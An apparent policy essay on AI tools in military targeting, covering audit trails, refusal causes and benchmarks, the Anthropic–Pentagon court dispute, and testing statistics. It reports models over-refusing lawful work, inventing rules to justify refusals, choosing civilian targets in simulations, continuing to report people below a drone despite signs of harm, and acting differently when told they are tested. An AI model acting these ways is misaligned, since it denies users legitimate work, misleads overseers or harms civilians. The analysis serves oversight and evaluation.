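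NPR sued for the military's secret 2020 assessment and received a redacted copy. According to the assessment, troops saw the van at 11:26 p.m. and an aircraft fired warning shots about 15 metres ahead of it at 11:27. NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) calculates that even at 15 miles an hour, the driver would have had two or three seconds to react. A pilot had reported explosions from inside the van, which he took as a sign of weapons, but the assessment couldn't establish what had exploded. Its analyst recommended a top-secret annex with the evidence that the men were combatants, if such evidence existed. In March 2023 Centcom said it had found no record that anyone wrote one, and the military apparently never spoke to Barakat.

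NPR's long account of the file does not mention Maven. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven's software detected a vehicle the human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in the attack. This became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. The claim therefore depends on one journalist's reporting, though she interviewed hundreds of people. The redacted parts of the assessment may cover the software, but the public cannot check.

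If Manson is right, the software worked correctly, since there was a vehicle. People decided that the men in it were hostile, and had about a minute to do so. A stored copy of the alert would show whether the screen displayed only "vehicle" or something more alarming, and how long before the first shot the commander received it. Those facts could shift some responsibility to the alert's designers or leave it with the commander. The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR's investigation but never released the results.

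The Barisha case may not be unusual. Shabibi writes that the number of Maven-assisted strikes in Iraq and Syria is still classified. Kraus's *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026) notes that Maven has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) quotes The Intercept's conclusion that it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role across enough cases, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

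### How long to keep records, and who may read them

Records of strikes should be kept for decades, because the statute of the International Criminal Court sets no time limit for prosecuting war crimes. A five-year limit would have allowed someone to delete the Barisha alert before the public knew it existed. Limited storage is not a good reason to delete records. If each case takes up 50 megabytes of text and images, 1,000 cases a day come to about 18 terabytes a year, which fits on one large hard drive. Video needs much more space, but the system can save only the minutes that people watched.

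The archive should also keep rejected cases, because investigators can't tell from approvals alone whether reviewers ever refused anything. It should keep old models too, because an armed force that leaves the only copy of a model with its supplier may have nothing to test when an investigation starts. Kraus recounts that after Google left Maven, the project kept using algorithms Google had developed, which another firm maintained until Apple bought that firm in early 2020 and stopped the work.

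The most serious objection to keeping such detailed records is the need for secrecy. An enemy who stole the log could learn which features keep a building below the threshold, which telephones the attacker intercepts and which officers approved strikes. That risk is a good reason not to publish the records, but a weaker reason to withhold them from investigators with security clearances, who handle equally sensitive files. Secrecy can also hide mistakes. The New York Times found that a 2019 bombing in Syria had killed dozens of civilians and that the military had kept it from public view.

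Designers can reduce the conflict between secrecy and review by classifying each field of the record separately. If one intercept makes the whole record top secret, few people will read the approver's reasons. With separate fields, an investigator with a lower clearance can see the times, warnings and decisions, along with a note that a source exists and the name of someone who can describe it.

The hash chain can support redaction if the system hashes each field separately and builds the entry's hash from those hashes. A reader of a redacted record can then confirm that the visible fields are original. The system needs to add a secret random number to short fields before hashing them. Otherwise anyone could hash "approved" and "rejected" and see which one matches the redacted field's hash.

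Readers outside the chain of command could include an inspector general, a legislative committee or a court. An inspector general can move quickly and has cleared staff, but works inside the same department. A legislative committee is more independent, though its members may be reluctant to embarrass a government of their own party. Whoever has the right to read the record also needs a deadline by which the military must deliver it. The Minab investigators examined computer logs, and Centcom has held their report since April, so good records alone don't guarantee that anyone outside will learn what was in them. A rule could require that a copy of the record go automatically to the inspector general within, say, 30 days of any credible report of civilian deaths.

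### Blame for the last person who clicked

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) warns about records that are accurate but incomplete. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

Her first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. The control room had no direct indicator for the water level in a crucial tank, although the automated system received that information. Managers had also tolerated a faulty filter for weeks and had workers cut corners when testing valves. Early headlines blamed human error, and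 a log of commands alone would have seemed to confirm this, since the operators did switch off the pumps.

An approval entry in a targeting system has the same defect. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the September hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", Oliverio reports. One officer in Manson's book, whom Kraus quotes, described agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions as "Accept. Accept. Accept.", which a log would list as three human decisions.

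Blame can also fall on people earlier in the process. Albergotti's unnamed sources attribute the Minab strike to the people who collect intelligence and study satellite photographs. Analysts may have missed the school, but CNN's sources described senior commanders who passed over warnings, and the demand for an overwhelming first day came from even higher up. An audit trail that starts when an analyst opens a file misses decisions made above the analyst, so it should also include orders about the number of targets, changes to thresholds and the staff on duty.

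Commanders could misuse Elish's idea to escape responsibility they should bear. An approver with legal authority to strike can usually send a case back. Her argument concerns people with limited knowledge, capacity or control, and a full record lets an investigator examine each. The stored screen shows what the approver knew. The time and the length of the queue show whether careful review was possible. Earlier refusals, and what superiors did about them, show whether the approver could really say no. In the invented case, Colonel D never saw the map entry, but the age warning was on the page and one click would have opened the image, so the colonel shares the blame with the sergeant, the captain and the brigadier.

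### Checking whether the approvals mean anything

Auditors should start with review times, but instead of relying on an average, they should count the very short reviews and check whether they cluster when the queue is long. If a reviewer approves 300 cases with a median time of four minutes, 60 of them may still have taken under ten seconds. A short review isn't always careless, since the same person may have studied the building the day before. If so, the record will include that earlier work.

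Auditors should track how often people reject or change the tool's recommendations, as well as the share of cases in which someone overrides a safeguard. If the rejection rate falls from 8 per cent to 1 per cent in the week the daily target quota doubles, better recommendations are unlikely to be the cause.

People outside the command should then read some records in full. They should choose the cases themselves, at random and after the strikes, or they will see the tidiest files. The sample need not be large. If nobody opened any evidence in 5 per cent of the approved cases, a sample of 59 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them:

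1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 0.95

To be equally confident of finding a fault that affects only 1 per cent of cases, they would need 299. A small office could manage either number, even with 1,000 approvals a day.

Keeping such a record means watching operators second by second, and they have reason to object. A commander could use viewing times to punish the slowest reviewers, who may be the most careful. People who expect punishment will learn to leave images open and to write safe, empty reasons. They may also move their real discussions to the telephone, where they won't be logged.

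Limiting how the records are used can address much of this. Commanders could see totals for a whole team but not for individuals, and only an investigator with a case number could open one person's viewing times. The rules should forbid using those times for promotion or discipline, except where someone has falsified a record or knowingly hidden evidence. A detailed log also gives operators some protection. If Sergeant L had asked for another hour to check the map and Captain M had refused, the sergeant would want that exchange on record.

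## When the tool should refuse, and how refusals are measured

An audit trail can show that an operator's request got no useful answer, but finding out why takes more work. In a refusal, the tool gives no answer because a rule or its training forbids the request. Other causes can also leave the operator without an answer, and each needs a different remedy.

### Four causes of a missing answer

Suppose an analyst asks for a summary of an intercepted call in which two men discuss a killing, and the tool returns one vague sentence. There are several possible causes. The developer may have trained the model to avoid violent subjects. A filter, a separate program that scans requests and answers, may have removed the rest of the answer. The customer's staff may have switched the function off because the supplier's contract forbids this use. Or the tool may have abstained because the recording was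 so poor that it had too little evidence.

| Cause | Who can change it | How visible a change is | What would help the analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The developer, or anyone else who can retrain a copy of the model | Hidden until someone reruns a fixed set of requests | A different model |
| Filter outside the model | Whoever runs the servers, often within minutes | Clear from the settings, if someone logs them | New settings |
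| Contract or usage policy | The supplier and the customer, by agreement | Clear to anyone who can read the contract, but not on the screen | A new clause or another supplier |
| Abstention | The engineers who set the threshold or the instructions | Measurable by testing each setting | Better evidence |

If a tool abstains because a recording is unclear, a clearer recording should let it answer, but this won't help if the tool is refusing because a filter reacts to the word "kill". Developers who have a model's weights can remove most of its refusals, so a buyer shouldn't treat trained refusals as permanent.

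The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how these causes combined in Anthropic's Claude. The commercial version had safety training, real-time safeguards that could sometimes intervene, and a usage policy. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, had a monitor that gave each request a risk score, but the monitor couldn't block anything and Anthropic couldn't see the scores. The usage policy for the Pentagon banned lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it, so the ban depended entirely on the Pentagon keeping to its contract.

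Confusing the versions can cause over-refusal, the refusal of a request that is lawful and legitimate for that user. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its staff's requests because it was set up for the general public. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work, without anyone having to settle a question of principle.

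### Two benchmarks with very different results

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse legitimate military requests. The researchers asked US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, for realistic and common queries that a model might consider unsafe. The veterans wrote 221 queries without help from AI, and the researchers tested 31 public models and three military ones on them.

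A program searched each reply for phrases such as "I can't". If it found one, another language model classified the reply as a hard refusal on grounds of safety or policy, a deflection (a reply that stays generic or changes the subject), or a statement that the model lacked the information. The researchers counted blank replies separately because they probably came from filters, which are easier to remove than trained behaviour. The table gives the results for five of the models, in per cent.

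| Model | Answered | Refused | Deflected | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7 | 25.8 | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6 | 33.5 | 6.5 | 12.8 |
| MiniMax M2 | 8.7 | 69.7 | 21.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2 | 95.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 1.8 | 98.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A model's refusal rate can depend on its settings. Grok 4.1 Fast refused 41.6 per cent of the queries with its reasoning mode off and 83.3 per cent with it on. A buyer who tests one setting and installs the other could get twice as many refusals as expected.

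Everyone who wrote the paper works for EdgeRunner AI, which sells military models, and they conclude that armed forces need specialised models that never refuse. That is a reason for caution, although the company also published the embarrassing result that one of its own military models refused 96.7 per cent of the queries. The company released only one of its three query sets, and a language model wrote that one, so outsiders can't check whether the veterans' 221 queries were all lawful and common.

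The benchmark probably also undercounts deflections. A vague reply without a phrase like "I can't" never reaches the second model, so it counts as an answer. The researchers tried using the second model alone, but it mislabelled many full answers as refusals, apparently because the violent content triggered its safety training.

In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) found hardly any refusals. They used Claude, GPT and Gemini models to turn passages from the US law of war manual, the rules of engagement and the military's ethics regulation into 519 multiple-choice questions, then checked the questions by hand. One question is what mainly limits an attack that would probably kill 15 civilians but bring a significant military advantage. The correct answer is based on the rules of proportionality and precautions.

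Of the 21 models tested, Qwen 3 Next 80B refused the most questions, at nine (1.7 per cent). Five models refused between two and seven questions each, and the other 15 refused none.

The choice of models explains little of the gap, because the gap also appears in some models that took both tests. GPT-5 Mini refused 94.7 per cent of the veterans' queries and none of the questions in ARMOR 2025, and DeepSeek R1 refused 25.8 per cent and 1.3 per cent respectively. The main difference is that FitzGerald and colleagues wanted queries that were likely to provoke a refusal, while Johns and colleagues reviewed their questions to avoid violence. A model can also answer a multiple-choice question with just a letter, without writing anything it might have been trained not to write.

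Screening didn't remove everything that triggered refusals. Claude 3.5 Haiku and LLaMA 3 8B refused questions about when troops may fire, apparently because of terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent", and Qwen refused some about the law of neutrality. But wrong answers were a much bigger problem than refusals. Qwen's average accuracy was 82.4 per cent, so most of its failures were confident choices of the wrong rule.

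Neither benchmark gives the refusal rate for ordinary staff work, which depends on the mix of requests. Suppose a model refuses 90 per cent of sensitive requests like the veterans' and 2 per cent of all others. If 50 of a headquarters' 1,000 daily requests are sensitive, the model will refuse 64 of the 1,000. If 200 are sensitive, it will refuse 196 of the 1,000. A buyer can get a better estimate by collecting a few hundred real requests from the staff who will use the tool.

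### Counting both kinds of mistake

Both groups of researchers meant to ask only lawful questions, so they count every refusal as an error. A model that answered everything, including a request to plan a massacre, would get a perfect refusal score on both tests. A test of whether refusals are useful must also include unlawful requests.

In an invented trial, military lawyers label 1,000 requests and find 50 of them unlawful.

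| | Refused | Answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful requests | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Lawful requests | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The tool refuses 40 of the 50 unlawful requests (80 per cent) and 95 of the 950 lawful ones (10 per cent). Of its 135 refusals, only 40 (30 per cent) are warranted. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise the 80 per cent figure even though most of the tool's refusals are wrong.

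Unlawful requests are probably much rarer than one in 20 in a disciplined force. If only five of the 1,000 requests were unlawful, the same tool would stop four of them and block about 100 lawful requests, so only about 4 per cent of its refusals would be warranted. Operators who are nearly always right to dismiss a refusal will soon dismiss the warranted ones too.

The 80 per cent figure also holds only if people give up after one attempt. If someone rewords an unlawful request twice, and each of the three attempts has an independent 20 per cent chance of success, the chance of getting an answer rises to 49 per cent. Evaluators should therefore record whether a person eventually got the answer, as well as how often the tool refused.

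### Who should judge whether a request is lawful

A refusal can get soldiers killed. Troops who ask how an enemy's roadside bombs work usually want to survive them, and FitzGerald and colleagues point out that soldiers often have to understand terrorist tactics to defend against them. Refusals also raise the question of who should decide how a tool is used. A commander answers to military courts and an elected government, while a company's engineers answer to neither and know nothing about the operation. Thayer's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), from the advocacy group America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. It objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a tool that missions depend on, because this creates uncertainty. Staff can't plan around a function that fails without warning during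 an operation, as they can around one the tool has never had.

Those who want tools to refuse can appeal to a duty that soldiers already have. Many countries' military law requires soldiers to disobey clearly unlawful orders, but this protects civilians only if the order passes through people who might object. When software lets a much smaller staff do the same work, far fewer people are in a position to object. Officers can't pressure software by threatening it with a court martial, and even if a commander gets round its refusal, the refusal causes a delay and leaves a record, so nobody can later claim that the problem never came up.

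A request may also be lawful only because legislators did not foresee what AI could do. Anthropic argued that AI makes surveillance possible on a scale that existing law was not written to address.

But a language model judges a request from its text, which may be false or incomplete. An officer who wants to hit a school can call it a barracks. Someone planning a massacre and someone trying to prevent one could both ask how many civilians sleep in a building. Johns and colleagues found that models were better at spotting facts stated in a scenario, such as signs of hostile intent, than at resolving ambiguity or applying proportionality under uncertainty. At Minab, the target record described the school as a military facility, so a request to plan the strike would have looked lawful, and a model would have had no reason to refuse it.

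This lack of context is a strong argument against broad refusals, but it doesn't rule out narrow ones. If the wording of a request makes it unlawful in any circumstances, as when someone asks for the targets that will kill the most civilians, refusing it hardly hinders lawful users. If lawfulness depends on facts that aren't in the request, the tool should pass the question to a person who can find them out.

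### "Any lawful use" and the dispute with Anthropic

The argument over who decides went to court in 2026. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon at first accepted these limits, and it gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance while they were in force.

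In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses", and the January 2026 AI strategy then made such terms standard. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It objected to autonomous weapons because Claude wasn't yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. Better models could remove that objection, but they would strengthen its objection to surveillance.

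An "any lawful use" clause lets the customer decide which lawful uses to permit. This is practical because no contract can list every future mission. But the clause doesn't change the model's training or filters, so the tool may still refuse lawful requests. The clause also permits uses for which the tool is unreliable, and the buyer has to find those by testing.

On 24 February, Defense Secretary Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that their concerns were "understandable" but that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company three days to accept. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats were inconsistent, since the first treated the company as a danger and the second treated it as indispensable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. On 27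 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon within hours. The court order cites an article that claimed to reproduce an internal memo in which Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's agreement as "safety theater". Amodei was a competitor who had just lost a customer, and the order doesn't give the agreement's terms. "Safety layer" could mean extra training, a filter or a monitor that blocks nothing. A buyer should ask which of these it is, who can switch it off and whether the customer would notice if they did.

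Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it under two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company provisionally in March and more fully on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair procedure. The law in that case defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she found Anthropic didn't fit the definition. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official whose memo called the company hostile, had emailed Amodei the day after the formal designation to say they were "very close" to a deal. Lin added that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

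The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, was more sympathetic to the government and declined in April to suspend the other designation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

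The law in the Washington case covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training a model to decline certain tasks counts as manipulation. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but said the definition turned "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts, like the "sabotage" listed beside it. She warned that the government could now punish any contractor that enforced a restriction the government disliked.

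The court relied partly on Claude's past refusals of government requests. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary sympathetic to the Pentagon, lists refused requests about threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved these problems. Neither account gives the number of requests Claude refused or the total it received, so the refusal rate can't be calculated from them.

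On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still pending, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings for the executive.

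Unless the full court changes the ruling, a supplier that openly and in good faith trains a model to refuse certain tasks risks exclusion from Pentagon work. The National Law Review adds that the same reasoning could cover ordinary features, such as a supplier's ability to cut off a customer who doesn't pay. Suppliers might respond by removing refusals or, worse for everybody, hiding them. A safer course is to list every known trained refusal in the contract and have the customer accept it. The majority said the Pentagon feared losing functions it "deems contractually authorized", so a restriction both sides have signed should be easier to defend, though the ruling doesn't guarantee this.

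### What the tool should do when it won't answer

Some tools deliberately give a worse answer without telling the operator. A contract should forbid this silent degradation, because an honest analyst may take a thin summary for a complete one and send it to the approver. The best argument for silent degradation is that a clear refusal shows a spy or a malicious insider which words to change. But honest users greatly outnumber spies, and the contract should rely on the audit trail to detect insiders, since it can flag anyone who keeps rewording a refused request. Deflection is the closest thing to silent degradation that FitzGerald and colleagues measured, though their method would miss the best-disguised cases.

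When a refusal is stated, the operator learns that the tool is withholding an answer and why. A useful message might read, "Filter 12 blocked this request because it names a hospital. The duty legal adviser can review it." The software around the model should write such messages wherever possible, because it can identify which filter acted. A model's account of its refusal is less reliable. Johns and colleagues observed that some models invent rules when asked to justify their actions, and an officer might waste an hour looking for a regulation that doesn't exist.

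Referral sends the request to a military lawyer, who can look at the evidence, question the operator and allow or reject the request. Johns and colleagues propose a related design, in which a separate program checks the model's outputs against military rules and sends doubtful ones to a human decision-maker. Referral works only if there are enough lawyers. In the invented trial, 135 refusals at ten minutes each would take 22.5 hours of a lawyer's time. If engineers cut the wrongly blocked requests from 95 to 19, the work would take less than ten hours. The share of referrals that were warranted would rise from 30 to 68 per cent, which would give the lawyer a better reason to read each one carefully.

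The supplier should not decide on exceptions to the tool's limits. Michael stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policies. Whatever the company said at that meeting, calling a supplier during an operation would cause a long delay and leave the decision to someone who lacks both the facts and the authority to make it. A military lawyer has better access to the facts but works for the same command as the operator, so the audit trail should keep the lawyer's answer and reasons for outside review.

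A logged override, like the emergency override for old records, gives an authorised person the answer at once and leaves the review until later. This suits information that soldiers need quickly to protect themselves, such as how to treat casualties of a chemical attack. It suits strike planning much less, because the review may come after people have died.

| Response | Where it fits | Main danger |
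|---|---|---|
| Silent degradation | Nowhere in a targeting tool | The operator takes a partial answer for a full one |
| Stated refusal with a reason | Requests that are unlawful on their face | The reason is wrong or too vague to act on |
| Referral to a legal adviser | Requests whose lawfulness depends on the facts | A long queue, or a lawyer under pressure to agree |
| Logged override | Urgent information for protection or medical care | Overriding becomes a habit |

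The effect of an override also depends on why the tool didn't answer. If a filter blocked the request, an override can let it through. It can't undo a trained refusal, so the system has to send the request to another approved model or to a person with the right manual. If a contract forbids the use, an override may breach it, so the two sides should agree beforehand on how to handle emergencies. If the tool abstained because it lacked evidence, no override should be available, because a forced answer would be a guess that the next reader may mistake for intelligence.

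## Testing the tool before use and checking it afterwards

A model can classify buildings accurately and still contribute to a wrongful strike, because its database is out of date or the people using it have no time to disagree. In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey (2026) argue that evaluators should therefore test the whole system, including the data, the screens, the operators, the chain of command and the pace of work. If they test everything at once, though, they won't know what caused a failure, so it is easier to start with the model and then add the data, the people and finally the real operation.

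| Stage | What evaluators measure | Example of a pass mark | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | Share of known schools, clinics and homes that it marks as targets; calibration error | At most 1% for each kind of building | A headquarters above the command that will use the tool |
| Tool with its real data | Share of old, conflicting or protected records that it holds back | Every record past the age limit, and 95% of known conflicts | The same headquarters, with the office that runs the database |
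| People at wartime pace | Share of planted errors caught, time per case, sound targets rejected | 90% caught, with at most 10% of sound targets rejected | The same headquarters, with military lawyers |
| Live use | Error rate in a random sample of recommendations; reports of civilian harm | Suspend the tool if the rate is twice that of the tests | The defence ministry, before the operation starts |

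These pass marks are invented. Real ones should follow from how many wrong strikes the authorities will accept. Suppose the limit is one wrong strike per 1,000 targets, and 20 of every 1,000 entries on the list are wrong. If the tool holds back ten of those 20, reviewers have to catch nine of the other ten. If it holds back only two, they have to catch 17 of the other 18. No test could show that a tool meets a limit of zero.

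The supplier can advise on what is achievable but shouldn't set the pass marks, and a commander who is short of targets shouldn't be able to lower them alone.

### How many trials a pass mark needs

Suppose a model makes no errors in 300 trials. If its true error rate were 1 per cent, it would still have about a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score:

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

If a tool makes no errors in 300 independent trials, evaluators can be 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below about 1 per cent, but they can't claim a lower rate with the same confidence. A shortcut called the rule of three puts the upper limit at 3/*n* after *n* independent trials without an error. At 1,000 targets a day, a rate of 1 per cent means ten errors a day. According to Shoker and Dorsey, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the Iran war. An error rate of 1 per cent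 would have meant about 130 wrong targets.

To show that the error rate is below 0.1 per cent, evaluators need about 3,000 trials without an error. Each error they find raises the number of trials needed.

| Errors found | Trials needed to show a rate below 1% | Trials needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 474 | 4,740 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 775 | 7,750 |

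Evaluators have to choose a row before they start. If they keep adding trials until the result looks good, the 95 per cent no longer holds. If engineers repair the fault behind an error, the count starts again, because the earlier trials tested a different tool.

A good tool can also fail a short test. One with a true error rate of 0.05 per cent, half the limit, has a 22 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error. If the contract allows up to three errors in 7,750 trials, its chance of passing rises to 46 per cent. Suppliers therefore have a reason to pay for longer tests.

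The trials also have to be independent. Thirty photographs each of 100 buildings make 3,000 pictures, but if the model tends to repeat its mistake on every picture of the same building, the test provides little more evidence than 100 trials. A model with a perfect score could then still have a true error rate of 3 per cent. Similarly, if only 30 of 3,000 different buildings are schools, a model with a perfect score could still be wrong on about 10 per cent of schools.

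Establishing the right answers takes most of the time. At half an hour per building, 3,000 buildings take 1,500 hours, or about two weeks for twenty analysts. Staff can then rerun the set on a new model in hours.

### What benchmarks and simulations leave out

A multiple-choice benchmark such as ARMOR 2025 supplies the facts and includes the right answer among the options. At Minab, the people preparing the strike had the facts wrong, so knowing the legal rules would not have helped them. Shoker and Dorsey add that such tests don't cover the effects of stress, rank and time pressure, or the loss of skill among people who rely on a machine for years.

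Simulations come somewhat closer to real use because one decision affects the next. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated air conflicts, 30 with each of three commercial models. In each simulation, one model played six imaginary countries, which chose three actions per turn from a list of 30, for 14 turns. Five of the listed actions were strikes on civilian places such as a hospital or a refugee camp. Drinkall gave each strike on a civilian or dual-use site a casualty figure based on three real attacks, for example 210 for a hospital and 5 for a bridge.

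LLaMA 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian targets per run, while GPT-4o chose 1.50 and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. Only the difference between LLaMA and Gemini was statistically significant. Depending on the model, 5 to 20 of the 30 runs included at least one strike on a civilian target. The average casualty figure for strikes on civilian and dual-use sites rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, which a test made of single questions could not have shown.

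The shares of runs sound worse than the behaviour of any one simulated country, because each run contains 252 choices. Even LLaMA's 3.47 civilian strikes per run are only about 1.4 per cent of those choices. But the list of actions labelled the hospital as a hospital, so bad intelligence can't explain these strikes. Drinkall doesn't claim to predict how adapted military systems would behave, and newer models have replaced all three tested. The method is more useful to a buyer than the scores, because staff can rerun it with their own model and list of actions.

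Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) tested whether newer models recognise targets in pictures. Vals, a San Francisco model-evaluation company, tested 14 models from eight developers (EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests*, 2026). In one exercise, the researchers showed the models satellite photographs of Minab from 2024 and 2025, in which a wall separates a school from a military compound, and asked them to mark military targets. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69 per cent of trials (IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*). That was double the rate of any other company's model, and OpenAI's three models never marked it (NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*).

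The result suggests that newer photographs might not have been enough to save the school in the real strike if a model like this had examined them. But the 69 per cent comes from many trials on a single site, so it shows how consistently the model makes this mistake, and very little about how often it mislabels schools in general. The researchers counted any box that covered the school, so one large box drawn round the whole area might also have counted. OpenAI's zero is hard to interpret without knowing how many genuine military buildings its models marked. Anthropic called the outcomes unacceptable, but said the study measures image recognition and not competence in a real operation. Nothing in the study suggests that Claude contributed to the February strike.

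A different Vals exercise shows that evaluators who score one picture at a time can miss a model's failure to stop when its reports appear to be leading to harm. Models looked at computer-generated drone images and reported what was below, and some reports led to a picture of the aftermath of an explosion. Kimi K3.1 Pro noted people lying on the ground, reasoned "Must not overthink safety" and again answered "human below". The description was correct, so a picture-by-picture test would have given it full marks. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* describes a sequence in which Claude Opus 5.5 stopped only after helping to identify four adults, who were civilians or surrendering soldiers, and two small children.

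Models may also behave differently when told they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. When he added one sentence saying that they were being tested for alignment with human values, the average fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's score went down. The most important factor had been the probability of success for 17 of the models, but with the added sentence it was civilian casualties for 12.

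Starting a war is a different decision from choosing a target, and real tests are rarely labelled so plainly. But evaluators can easily check whether a tool behaves differently when it is being tested by running the same cases twice, once as an obvious test and once in the format of an ordinary day's work. If the results differ, the second set is the better guide to live use.

### Planting errors for people to find

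To test the tool with its data, evaluators put known faults into a copy of the database and see which ones the tool holds back. They then give the staff who will use the tool a mix of similar faults and sound cases, at the pace commanders expect in war.

| Planted error | How to make it | What counts as a catch |
|---|---|---|
| Stale record | Take a former barracks that is now a clinic and restore its old label | Someone corrects the label or removes the case before approval |
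| Stranded note | Leave the building's true use only in another system, like the 2019 note on Minab | The tool or a reviewer finds the note and acts on it |
| Protected site | Add a school to the no-strike list, inside the blast area, after nomination | The final check or a reviewer stops the case |
| Confident wrong label | Mark a food market "vehicle depot, 97 per cent" | A reviewer rejects the label after looking at the image |

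Sending a case with a planted error back for more evidence should count as catching the error. Evaluators also have to record how many sound targets reviewers reject, since someone who rejects everything will catch every error. If reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate could be from about 71 to 87 per cent, so it's safer to require the lower figure to meet the pass mark.

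Test results are more useful to a commander when they include the time staff had for each case. In a hypothetical trial, staff catch 85 of 100 planted errors when they have 15 minutes per case, and 60 when they have three minutes. At those rates, if 20 of every 1,000 targets are wrong, staff would miss three at the slower pace and eight at the faster one. The commander can then decide whether the extra speed is worth five more wrong strikes. A third group working without the tool would show whether it helps at all.

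In the West Point experiment the advice was wrong at random, so errors were common. A realistic exercise has to keep them rare, because people who expect every fifth case to be false will check more carefully than they would on an ordinary night shift. This makes the exercise long, since planting 100 errors at a rate of one in 50 takes 5,000 cases. At 15 minutes each, those cases would take 1,250 hours, or just over five days for twenty reviewers working 12-hour shifts. Spreading the planted errors over several routine exercises would make this easier to fit in.

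The test participants should be the staff who will be on duty, because a handpicked team of instructors would catch more errors than they would. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for targeting posts (The Decoder).

Airport security services insert false images of weapons into the pictures that baggage screeners see, to measure the screeners' attention during normal work. An armed force could do the same with nominations, but a planted case must never reach a weapon. The software would have to mark the case in a field that reviewers can't see, and remove it before it reaches the approver. Approvers should see planted errors only in exercises on a separate network.

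### Why the truth is hard to know after a strike

In live use, staff can recheck a random sample of recommendations before any strike is carried out. Finding out afterwards whether the strikes hit the right people is much harder. Aircraft footage can show a collapsed roof but not who was under it. The attacker may have no access to the site, relatives bury the dead quickly, and neighbours may say that a man one side calls a fighter was a farmer.

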